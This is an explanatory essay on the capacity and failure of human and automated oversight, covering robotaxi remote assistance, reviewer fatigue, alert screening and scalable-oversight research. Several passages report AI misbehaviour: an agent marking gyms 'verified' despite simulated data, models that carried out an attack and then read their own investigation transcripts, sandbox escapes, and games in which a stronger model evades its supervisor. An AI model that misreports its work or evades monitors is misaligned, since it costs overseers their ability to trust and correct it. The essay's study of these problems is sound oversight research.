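The model somewhat overstates the delays. If every request took exactly two minutes, the averages for 48 and 57 vehicles would be 6 and 21 minutes. The model also assumes that the number of vehicles on the move stays the same, as if the company sent out a replacement for each one that stopped. In a fixed fleet, waiting vehicles are out of service and make no new requests, which limits the queue and shortens the averages to about 7 and 11 minutes.

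None of these refinements helps much if something disturbs every vehicle at once. Suppose a storm makes requests ten times as frequent. The 48 vehicles would then make four requests a minute, which is eight minutes of work per minute. Eight operators would be busy constantly, so the fleet would need at least nine. With nine, the average time to resolution would be a little over three minutes. A single operator would get back to each vehicle only every 96 minutes. Since a vehicle drives for just 12 minutes before it needs help again, about 42 of the 48 would be stopped at any time.

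### Sharing a pool of operators

A company can shorten waits without hiring anybody if its operators share one queue. When two operators each supervise their own 48 vehicles, a request takes an average of 10 minutes to resolve. If they share all 96, the average falls to 5.6 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. With 20 operators sharing 960 vehicles, it is about 2.1 minutes, hardly more than the work itself takes.

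This calculation leaves out the effect of pooling on S, the time an operator needs to understand a vehicle's situation. S is longer with pooling because the operator who picks up a request has probably never seen that vehicle before. If S is one minute, each request takes three minutes of work. The 20 operators would then each need to do 24 minutes of work every 20 minutes, so they could not keep up with the 960 vehicles.

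Pooling also depends on requests being independent. A national pool can easily handle a storm in one small town, because operators who normally help vehicles elsewhere can take the extra requests. If a disturbance affects the whole fleet, 20 operators have enough work for 160, and sharing the queue doesn't help.

### Advice and remote driving

Fan-out depends heavily on what the operator does. An operator who drives a vehicle remotely must watch the road continuously, so the vehicle has no neglect time and the fan-out is 1 until the manoeuvre ends. An operator who gives advice answers a question, such as which lane to take round an obstruction, and leaves the driving to the vehicle's software.

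Most American self-driving vehicle companies say their remote staff only advise. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists cannot steer, brake or accelerate, and that a truck follows their suggestions only if it can find a safe way to do so. As a last resort, Tesla's operators can take control of a vehicle moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said it had never used it outside training.

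Delay also matters more in remote driving than in giving advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 65 mph travels almost 9 metres in that time. Waymo's signals take about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and its American centres, and about 250 between a car and its centres abroad. This difference matters less for advice, because the agent needs several seconds to look at the scene and reply, and the car has to deal with any sudden hazard by itself in the meantime.

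Bad advice can still cause a dangerous manoeuvre. All seven companies said their vehicles would disregard unsafe suggestions, but the senator's office points to a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. An operator who answers faster can supervise more vehicles, but may well make more mistakes of this kind if that means spending less time looking at each scene.

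### What robotaxi companies disclose

Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The number of moving cars per agent must be lower, since some of the fleet is always charging or parked. The fleet had grown to 4,000 by December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*, but it is unclear whether the number of agents had also grown.

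The figure of 43 is close to the 48 vehicles in the worked example, but this does not confirm the example. Waymo says in its letter to the senator that a typical interaction lasts only seconds and that the car resolves most of its questions itself before an agent answers. Each agent takes requests from a common pool and does not watch any particular car.

Waymo's published numbers imply an upper limit on how much help its cars receive. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars make about 400,000 paid trips a week, so agents can spend at most 1.8 minutes on an average trip. The real figure is presumably lower, because requests would pile up in long queues if agents had no spare time.

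Nobody outside the companies can do better than this, because calculating a neglect time requires knowing how often the vehicles send requests for help, and all seven companies refused to tell the senator. Waymo argued that the frequency of requests would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also treats its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, although it has published both numbers above. According to the senator's office, no federal standards govern remote assistance, so each company decides how many people are enough.

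### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes they also send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

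According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. For about five hours they had no notable trouble with the dark signals. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections until an agent replied, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot. It had already begun returning some at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power.

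The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. The figure in the filing is for stops, and only 829 cars were in the area, though SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports it as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

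The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited 53 minutes. The surge therefore overwhelmed the hotline for clearing cars out of the way as well as the agents who could have got the cars moving.

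The day's totals do not explain the backlog by themselves. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Even if every crossing had led to a 30-second request, the requests would have taken about 58 hours of work, or 50 minutes for each of 70 agents. The requests may have arrived in a short burst or taken much longer than usual. Few of the agents may have been able to answer them, since Waymo's agents handle only the types of request they are certified for. Waymo has not released the hourly figures that would settle this.

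Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he blamed an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software. The 7,000 crossings support this view, because the cars could evidently handle dark signals. But the system's design also included the rule for when a car should send a request, and that rule didn't account for how many other cars were sending them.

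Waymo staff can now mark an area as having a power cut. This gives the software in cars there the reason the signals are dark, so the cars send fewer requests to human agents. A sudden rise in these requests also sets off an alert. In terms of fan-out, marking the map is a single command to many robots, and it shortens the queue far more than hiring a few more agents would because one person's answer covers every car in the area.

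A disturbance can also come from inside the fleet. In Wuhan, China, a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. Cars that run the same software or depend on the same network can all need help at once, even when nothing unusual is happening around them.

### Why better vehicles can need a larger reserve

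Improvements in a vehicle's software lengthen its neglect time, which raises the fan-out on an ordinary day. Waymo says its cars make materially fewer requests per mile than they used to, but gives no figures. Motional, another robotaxi company, says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. The drop shows that this easily described problem has mostly gone and that the remaining interactions have a mixture of other causes. Motional doesn't disclose the total number of interactions, so the percentages don't show how far the number of requests fell.

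Suppose an improvement in the worked example cuts ordinary requests from one every two hours to one every 20 hours. If requests still take two minutes each, a single operator who is busy 80% of the time can look after 480 vehicles instead of 48. But the remaining requests are likely to be harder. If they take six minutes each, the operator can look after only 160 vehicles, and the average time to resolution rises from 10 minutes to 30.

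The larger difficulty comes from correlated requests. Suppose the improvement does nothing for power cuts, and during one every vehicle still asks for help every 12 minutes. The 480 vehicles then need more than 80 operators, as they would have before the improvement. But because the vehicles now handle everything else better, the company has one person on duty instead of the ten it would previously have had for a fleet of this size, so the shortage in an emergency is larger.

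A company can respond by keeping more staff than an ordinary day requires, but most of them will have little to do, which makes it harder to stay alert. It can also teach the vehicles to handle kinds of disturbance that somebody has already seen or imagined, as Waymo did after the power cut, but this will not prevent a surge of requests the first time a new kind occurs.

Reducing the fleet is quicker than either. Zoox, the robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told the senator that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and cuts the number of available robotaxis if necessary. In the example with 57 vehicles and one operator, withdrawing nine vehicles would cut the average time to resolution from 40 minutes to 10. A company has to act early, though, because vehicles already waiting in the road for answers may be unable to leave it, and Waymo had to bring its cars back to the depots in waves.

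### Waiting safely

A long queue is merely an inconvenience if the waiting vehicles are safe and out of the way. Aurora says its trucks must remain safe even if a specialist never replies, for example by pulling off the motorway. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop if they lose their connection. With defaults like these, a late answer loses time and money, and a company can reasonably plan for the average day and accept occasional delays.

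The San Francisco cars also had a default, which was to stop and wait. This was probably sensible for one car on an ordinary evening, but it became dangerous because so many did it at once, in traffic lanes, during an emergency. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, observes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so that clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. This may be difficult if remote assistance treats every car as a separate case. A default therefore needs testing with many vehicles using it together, and waiting in a parking space is much better than waiting in an intersection.

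In July 2026, the US road-safety regulator warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. Later that month, it said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for these vehicles. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the standards should specify what a vehicle does when its confidence drops and exactly what a remote helper may authorise. It also notes that crash statistics, on which Waymo does well, leave out problems such as a blocked ambulance.

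Some situations have no safe default. A car that stops on a railway crossing or in rising floodwater is in more danger than one that keeps moving, and a truck can't pull over where the road has no shoulder. The senator's office doubts that a vehicle can always stop safely without the advice it is waiting for.

Extra staff can make a prompt answer more likely. In the worked example, an operator supervising 48 vehicles is already busy when 80% of requests arrive. To be free for 99% of requests, a lone operator would have to be idle 99% of the time, which means supervising only 0.6 of a vehicle. Twenty operators sharing a queue could reach the same 99% with about 33 vehicles each, but only if the requests are independent.

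Even an operator who picks up the request immediately needs time to understand the scene. If the vehicle has five seconds to get off the crossing and the operator needs ten to see where it is, adding operators does not help. The vehicle has to act correctly without help in such places, or its owner has to keep it away from them.

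## How human checking weakens and how review can be rationed

Human reviewers are less consistent than the remote operators in the last section's calculations, who handled the two hundredth request of a shift as well as the first. Real reviewers miss more faults when faults are rare, and they lose skills they no longer practise. Both problems get worse as a system improves, because supervisors then have fewer faults to find.

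### Rare faults are easy to miss

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured the first effect with a task that resembles airport baggage screening. People looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but people gave up sooner because they had learned that there was usually nothing to find.

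Some of these misses may come from haste. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. This is encouraging for actions that can be delayed a few seconds, because the reviewer has time to withdraw a mistaken approval. The reviewer has no such chance if approval immediately deletes a database.

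Overall safety can improve even when the human check weakens. Suppose a person reviews 1,000 actions, and an improvement in the system cuts the harmful ones from 100 to 10. At the miss rates from the 2005 experiment, the reviewer would miss 16 harmful actions before the improvement and 3 after it. Harmful actions fall tenfold, but the number the reviewer misses falls only about fivefold. A company that still assumes its reviewers catch 84% of faults will be wrong, because they now catch 70%.

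### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking for trips under computer control, so the operator was the last safeguard. The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and looked up about one second before the impact.

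The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the actual operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and lacking adequate measures against complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

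The operator's lapse was not especially unusual. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to go along with a machine even when it is wrong.

The column also uses the academic Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which compares the human supervisor to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. The supervisor takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber. Blaming the operator may be fair, but it does not help the next operator stay alert.

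### Reliance and lost skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But an operator who rarely controls the process by hand gradually loses the skill to do so, and the machine tends to fail in unusual conditions that demand more skill than normal running. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need help, might require the greatest investment in operator training.

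*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the same argument about language-model agents. The person using an agent is usually also its supervisor, and has to follow its plan, tool calls and results while doing their own work. To save effort, people take shortcuts. The paper cites research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed the tests.

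Experience with a task doesn't fully protect against this. Even an expert may rely too heavily on an agent for work just outside their own field, such as when a skilled programmer has it write code in an unfamiliar language. A beginner may never develop the skill needed to check the agent's work, because the agent does the tasks that beginners normally learn from.

Much of this evidence comes from older forms of automation, from chatbots, and from developers' accounts of their own experience. It makes skill loss plausible but does not show how quickly it happens in people who supervise agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and contains no experiment of its own.

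Weak checking can also affect what the system learns. If a developer uses people's approvals as a training signal, a tired reviewer who approves anything fluent gives the same signal as a careful one who has found the work correct. Training then makes confident, easily skimmed summaries more common, and these make careful review less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility. It can arise without anyone intending it if approval stops being a good measure of correct work.

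### When approval becomes routine

People also pay less attention when a system asks for permission too often. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, the journalist Timothy Lee describes testing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on his own computer. It asked his permission before running commands that might do damage. He often did not understand what a command was for and soon got tired of approving them, so he gave blanket permission for many common commands. Mitchell and colleagues call the general problem "approval fatigue".

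Companies that use agents still stop them frequently. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, then analysed the survey answers about 86 systems in use or in pilot trials. In the survey, 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. People checked the results of 74% of the systems, and 52% used a language model as a judge, often alongside human checks.

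The interviews suggest that these limits are deliberate. Sixteen of the 20 teams gave their agents a fixed workflow, and many accepted a less capable agent to keep control of it. Only one team let an agent explore without such constraints, and it did so inside a sandbox with strict automatic checks on the results.

Limiting agents to ten steps between human interventions takes more of people's time as the agents do more work. An agent that takes 1,000 steps a day would need at least 100 interventions, and five such agents would need more than one a minute through an eight-hour day. The survey ran from late July to late October 2025, and many respondents came from the researchers' own networks and events, so current practice may differ. It also measured how often people intervene, but not how many faults they find.

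An approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is checking carefully. A reviewer who approves 99% of requests may have stopped reading them, or 99% of the requests may be harmless, and the two cases look the same until something goes wrong.

### Attention as a limited budget

If each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, sending more requests can reduce the number of harmful actions they catch. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for programming agents. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the guard escalates the rest to a person. The probability that the person judges an escalated action correctly is

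r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of actions they have reviewed so far and C is their capacity, the number they can review before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Suppose a queue of 100 actions contains ten harmful ones, spread evenly. If the guard escalates all 100, this reviewer catches between five and six of the harmful ones. If the guard instead lets 60 actions through without review, including one harmful one, the reviewer sees only 40, stays fairly fresh, and catches 8.5 of the remaining nine on average. The reviewer therefore catches about three more harmful actions, even though the guard let one through.

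Turan tested the model on 125 programming actions, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, and deliberately included many difficult cases. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. The guard used fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the others. Turan then varied the threshold in the simulation and counted how many of the 83 dangerous actions got through, either because the guard allowed them or because the reviewer was too tired to notice.

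| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at the best share | Dangerous actions that got through when all were escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed formula, since no human reviewers took part. The best shares also depend on an unusual set of actions, two thirds of which were dangerous. An agent doing ordinary work proposes far fewer dangerous actions, so 64% is not a suitable target.

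The order of the queue also matters, because in the formula an extra request does harm only if it comes before a dangerous one and tires the reviewer. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, adding harmless ones at the end could not reduce the number of dangerous actions caught. Sorting requests this way is possible when the work can wait. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66% of the systems that reported a tolerable response time could take minutes or longer.

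The formula also doesn't account for rest. Two fresh reviewers splitting the 100 actions would catch 8.7 of the ten harmful ones without a guard. That is slightly more than one reviewer catches with the guard, though the guard saves a person's time.

In his experiment, Turan also had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles, as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one concerned with compliance. Their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Real people might agree more or less than this, but a guard that matches one supervisor's judgement will probably seem too strict or too lax to another.

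### What a screen leaves for people to check

An automatic screen checks every action and passes only the suspicious ones to human reviewers. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful actions it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags.

Take a million actions with 100 harmful ones among them, and a screen with a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The screen flags 99 of the harmful actions. It also flags

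0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

harmless ones, which makes 10,098 alerts in total. Only 99 of these are real, or about 1%. The screen is wrong in 99 out of 100 alerts although it classifies 99% of all actions correctly, because there are so many more harmless actions to be wrong about.

At a minute per action, the screen still cuts one person's review of a million actions from 2,083 eight-hour shifts to 21, by limiting it to the alerts. But only one alert in a hundred is real, as in the hardest condition of the baggage experiment. With the same 30% miss rate, the reviewer would find 69 of the 99 harmful actions flagged and miss 30, compared with only one missed by the screen.

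For this reason, a less sensitive screen can be the better choice. Suppose a stricter threshold reduces the false-alarm rate to 0.1% but also reduces sensitivity to 90%. The screen now misses ten harmful actions instead of one, but about 8% of its 1,090 alerts are real. When real alerts are that common, people might miss around 16% of them, so they would find 76 harmful actions, seven more than before, in roughly a tenth of the time. These totals are only an illustration, because people may not check an agent's commands exactly as they search pictures.

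Improving the agent makes each alert less likely to be real. If the agent proposes only ten harmful actions in a million, the first screen still raises about 10,000 alerts, but only one in a thousand is real. Reviewers have as much work as before and even less reason to expect any particular alert to matter.

### Choosing which cases to escalate

Many systems report how confident they are in an answer, and a company can send the least confident answers to a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, developed a way of working out how much human review such an arrangement needs. If the system handles a share c of cases alone and gets a share a of those right, and people get a share h of the remaining cases right, then the overall success rate is

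R = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

The method looks for the threshold that requires the least human review while reaching a required R on one set of cases, then tests that threshold on cases it has not used.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 questions about medical records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. On their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. A ranking by accuracy would barely separate the two, but to reach a target of 76% accuracy, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

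The difference comes from how well each system's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers chose thresholds that would give 81% on the first half of the cases, to leave a margin for the second half. With cases picked at random, people would have had to check about 48% of either system's answers to reach 81%. Compared with random selection, Sonnet 5's confidence saved about twice as much review as GPT-5.4's. Some systems allowed almost no choice of threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gave only five different confidence values across all its answers.

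These figures assume that people get 90% of the reviewed cases right, because the study did not include actual reviews. Under that assumption, no threshold can raise the overall rate above 90%, however good the system is. If tired reviewers got only 75% right, GPT-5.4's 81% would fall by 0.392 × 15, or about 6 points, to 75%, which is below the target. Chatrath and colleagues also point out that reviewers' success may vary with the threshold, since the cases that reach them are likely to be difficult.

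An agent's confidence is an incomplete measure of risk, because risk also depends on how much damage a mistake would do. If the agent has a 5% chance of misnaming a file, and correcting the name costs £10, the expected loss is 50p. A 0.1% chance of deleting records worth £50,000 has an expected loss of £50. A reviewer who catches 70% of mistakes would save an average of 35p in the first case and £35 in the second. If each review costs £2, only the second action is worth checking, even though a mistake is 50 times as likely in the first.

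This calculation suits losses that someone can put a value on. When an action could cause a catastrophe, no saving in review time justifies skipping the check, and it is often better to make the action impossible.

### Sampling and planted errors

If reviewers see only the actions that a confidence or risk score flags, they never see the unsafe actions that the score misses. To find those, they also have to check a random sample of the actions that were not flagged. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed sent uncertain answers to experts and also checked a random share of the confident ones.

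Random sampling works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. If 1% of accepted actions are faulty, a sample of 500 will contain about five of them. In the example of a million actions, the first screen lets one harmful action through, and a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing it. If the reviewers find nothing wrong in that sample, they can be 95% confident only that the rate of harmful actions is below about 3 in 10,000, or 300 in a million, which is three times the rate before screening.

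Planting errors gives reviewers more to find. Airport security services do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Suppose a company adds 500 invented harmful actions to the 10,098 alerts. This takes the reviewers about one extra shift and raises the share of harmful items from 1% to nearly 6%, which may by itself make them more attentive. If they catch 350 of the 500, the company can estimate their detection rate at 70%, give or take four points. If they also found 69 real harmful actions, the alerts probably contained about 69/0.7, or 99, of which the reviewers missed about 30.

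The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones. If they are too obvious, the reviewers will seem better than they are. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted actions and look for little else. Planted actions must never reach the part of the system that carries actions out, because they could cause the kind of accident that review is meant to prevent.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when a reviewer misses planted errors, the employer should respond with a break, a change of task or more training. Employers could also track whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, as the authors admit, and an employer could use them against the reviewers they are meant to help. A reviewer who knows the employer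 counts disagreements may also start rejecting good work to look careful.

### Automated supervisors and shared errors

A language model can read far more than a person and does not get bored, so it is an obvious candidate for a supervisor. Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs of agent teams suggests that it would have plenty to find. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the agents' mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In one case, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

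Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading this unused evidence could have reached the error in 74% of the runs, compared with 33% for human review. The comparison is tentative because a language model made the assessments and nobody reran the tasks with a judge in place. Even when something flagged a problem, as happened in 31% of the runs, no response fully removed the error. The agents typically chose a different next step but kept the false belief that had led to the first one.

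A second screening program helps much less if it tends to make the same errors as the first. Suppose the second program, also with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate, examines the 10,098 alerts from the first. If its errors are independent, it passes on about 98 real alerts and 100 false ones, so about half of the alerts the reviewer sees are real. If it repeats 90% of the first program's false alarms, about 9,000 of them remain, and nearly all of the alerts are still false.

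Two screens are likely to share errors if they use the same model, learned from the same examples or read the same incomplete record. The investigation into the Hugging Face attack also had this weakness, because one of the two models that had carried out the attack read most of the transcripts. Giving the supervisor a different source of evidence can help more than giving it a different name or set of instructions. For example, if an agent wrongly states that a backup exists, a judge that relies on the statement will make the same mistake, but a program that tries to open the backup will find the error.

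The supervisor may also be less capable than the system it supervises. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues studied this with games between language models, in which one model supervises and the other tries to get past it. They used Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' scores. In chess, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score

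1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

which is 9% for a gap of 400 points. A supervision game can be kinder or harsher to the weaker side, so the researchers estimated separately how skill at supervising and skill at evading supervision rise with general ability.

They also examined a chain in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Smaller gaps in strength make each link more reliable, but every additional link is another chance to fail. If each of three links works 90% of the time, all three work only 73% of the time. With the best number of links and a total gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in a search for hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in a simulated conflict.

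These rates come from particular games between particular models, and a real supervisor may have advantages that the games leave out, such as the power to restrict the stronger system's access. But the results give little reason to expect that a trusted weak model can reliably supervise a much stronger one by itself. Its success also seems to depend heavily on the task, since its success rate was several times as high in the debate game as in the others.

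### Protecting the reviewer or managing the agent

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to treat the reviewer's attention and skill as seriously as the agent's abilities. Developers could have people record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it does not sway them. An agent could finish a sensible unit of work and present all the changes together, which is easier to judge than a series of isolated commands. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They would also separate reviewers from anyone who gains when the agent's work is approved, and drop targets that reward speed.

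Lee thinks ordinary management methods are enough. Organisations have always delegated work to people whose aims might differ from theirs, and they limit the damage without watching everything those people do. A new employee gets a key to one office rather than the whole building. It's easier to be strict with an agent, because a company can create a separate copy for each task and give it only the files the task needs. If the result is bad, the company deletes the copy and starts again. For software, most of the remaining safeguards already exist: automatic tests, review by an experienced developer, a record that allows any change to be reversed, and a gradual release that might begin with 1% of users.

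Both proposals reject a long series of permission requests. Instead, they would limit what an agent can do without asking and review its work in larger pieces. Lee expects programmers to spend more time on review as agents take over routine coding, and considers this an improvement, but Mitchell and colleagues would object that reviewers who no longer write code will gradually become worse at judging it.

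Lee's argument is strongest where a mistake stays inside the sandbox until somebody has checked the result. It depends on the sandbox being closed, which it was not in the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It is also weaker when the agent's work consists of actions with immediate outside effects, such as sending payments or messages, because the damage may occur before there is a finished product to inspect.

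Cost is the other point of disagreement. Lee quotes a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, which warns that competition might force companies to cut back on expensive human checks. He replies that good management lets a company keep both the benefits and the control, and that companies already choose different levels of review. A video game startup may skip formal review, while a hospital system may test an update for months. But a hospital can take that long partly because its competitors face similar demands, which isn't true in every industry. The measures Mitchell and colleagues propose would add to the cost. If reviewers spent one day a week working without AI, a fifth of their working time would go into maintaining their skill. Mitchell and colleagues also mention early evidence that people like systems less when the design discourages them from relying too much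 on AI.

Neither side has tested its whole proposal. A company that follows Lee's advice would still need experienced developers who can recognise and reject a bad change. It would have to keep them in practice somehow, as airlines do by encouraging pilots to fly by hand occasionally.

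## Approving limits and updates instead of single actions

If a company cannot have people approve every action a system takes, it can have them approve the limits on those actions and each new version of the system before it takes over. These decisions come up far less often, so a person has days to think about them instead of seconds. In the commercial cooling plants, for example, people agreed on 83 limits, and the controller then took 288 actions a day within them.

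Manheim compares three kinds of limit that let people supervise at this slower pace: provable limits, circuit breakers and dynamic safety envelopes.

### A distance rule with a proof

Manheim's example of a provable limit is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin with two cars in a single lane. The rear car must stay far enough back to avoid a collision even if the front car suddenly brakes hard. The minimum distance is

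d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by at most a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b_min. The rule assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 5 and b_max = 8 m/s². The minimum distance is then 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 56.25, or about 55 metres.

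If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. In the proof, the front car brakes harder, so once the two speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or when both cars have stopped, and the formula keeps it above zero in both cases. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small, so it covers the whole journey. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later verified the rule formally, along with a version for cars driving towards each other.

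The proof holds no matter how the car chooses its route, which makes the rule useful for a system that keeps learning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car causes only one death per billion hours. Any change to its planning software would mean driving those miles again. With RSS, the planner can change while the distance rule stays the same, and people can discuss four numbers instead of a neural network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers.

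The guarantee holds only if the assumed numbers are right. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the safe distance is 66 metres, and a car following at 55 metres could hit it. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would remove this risk, but it would require a gap of 111 metres, which is too long for traffic to flow normally.

Slow change can also invalidate the proof. If wear reduces the rear car's braking from 5 to 4.5 m/s², the car needs a gap of about 66 metres, but the formula still gives 55 until somebody updates b_min. The rule therefore depends on regular brake tests.

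RSS is also not meant to prevent every accident. A car with others on all sides cannot stop them from hitting it, so the rules guarantee only that the car will not cause a crash. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, adds that the required responses can make the ride uncomfortable and increase fuel use.

### Circuit breakers

Most systems do not have equations as simple as those for braking. A circuit breaker needs no model, because it stops the system when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Financial markets use circuit breakers that limit how far a price can move.

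People can approve such a threshold quickly, but Manheim considers it much weaker than a provable limit because it has no connection to how the system works. He points out that momentum ignition, in which trading algorithms set off a price movement, still occurs in markets with circuit breakers.

A breaker that measures the speed of change will also miss slow changes. If it stops trading when a price falls 10% in a day, a price that falls 1% a day can lose 26% in 30 trading days without triggering it. A threshold on the total fall would catch this, but it would also stop trading during a long, ordinary decline. A breaker also helps only if stopping is safe, and it was not safe for the robotaxis in San Francisco.

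### Limits that people revise

Manheim proposes the dynamic safety envelope as a compromise. The system acts at its own speed within set limits while a program monitors for signs that conditions have changed. If the program finds any, people decide whether the limits still make sense, and the system keeps working within them in the meantime.

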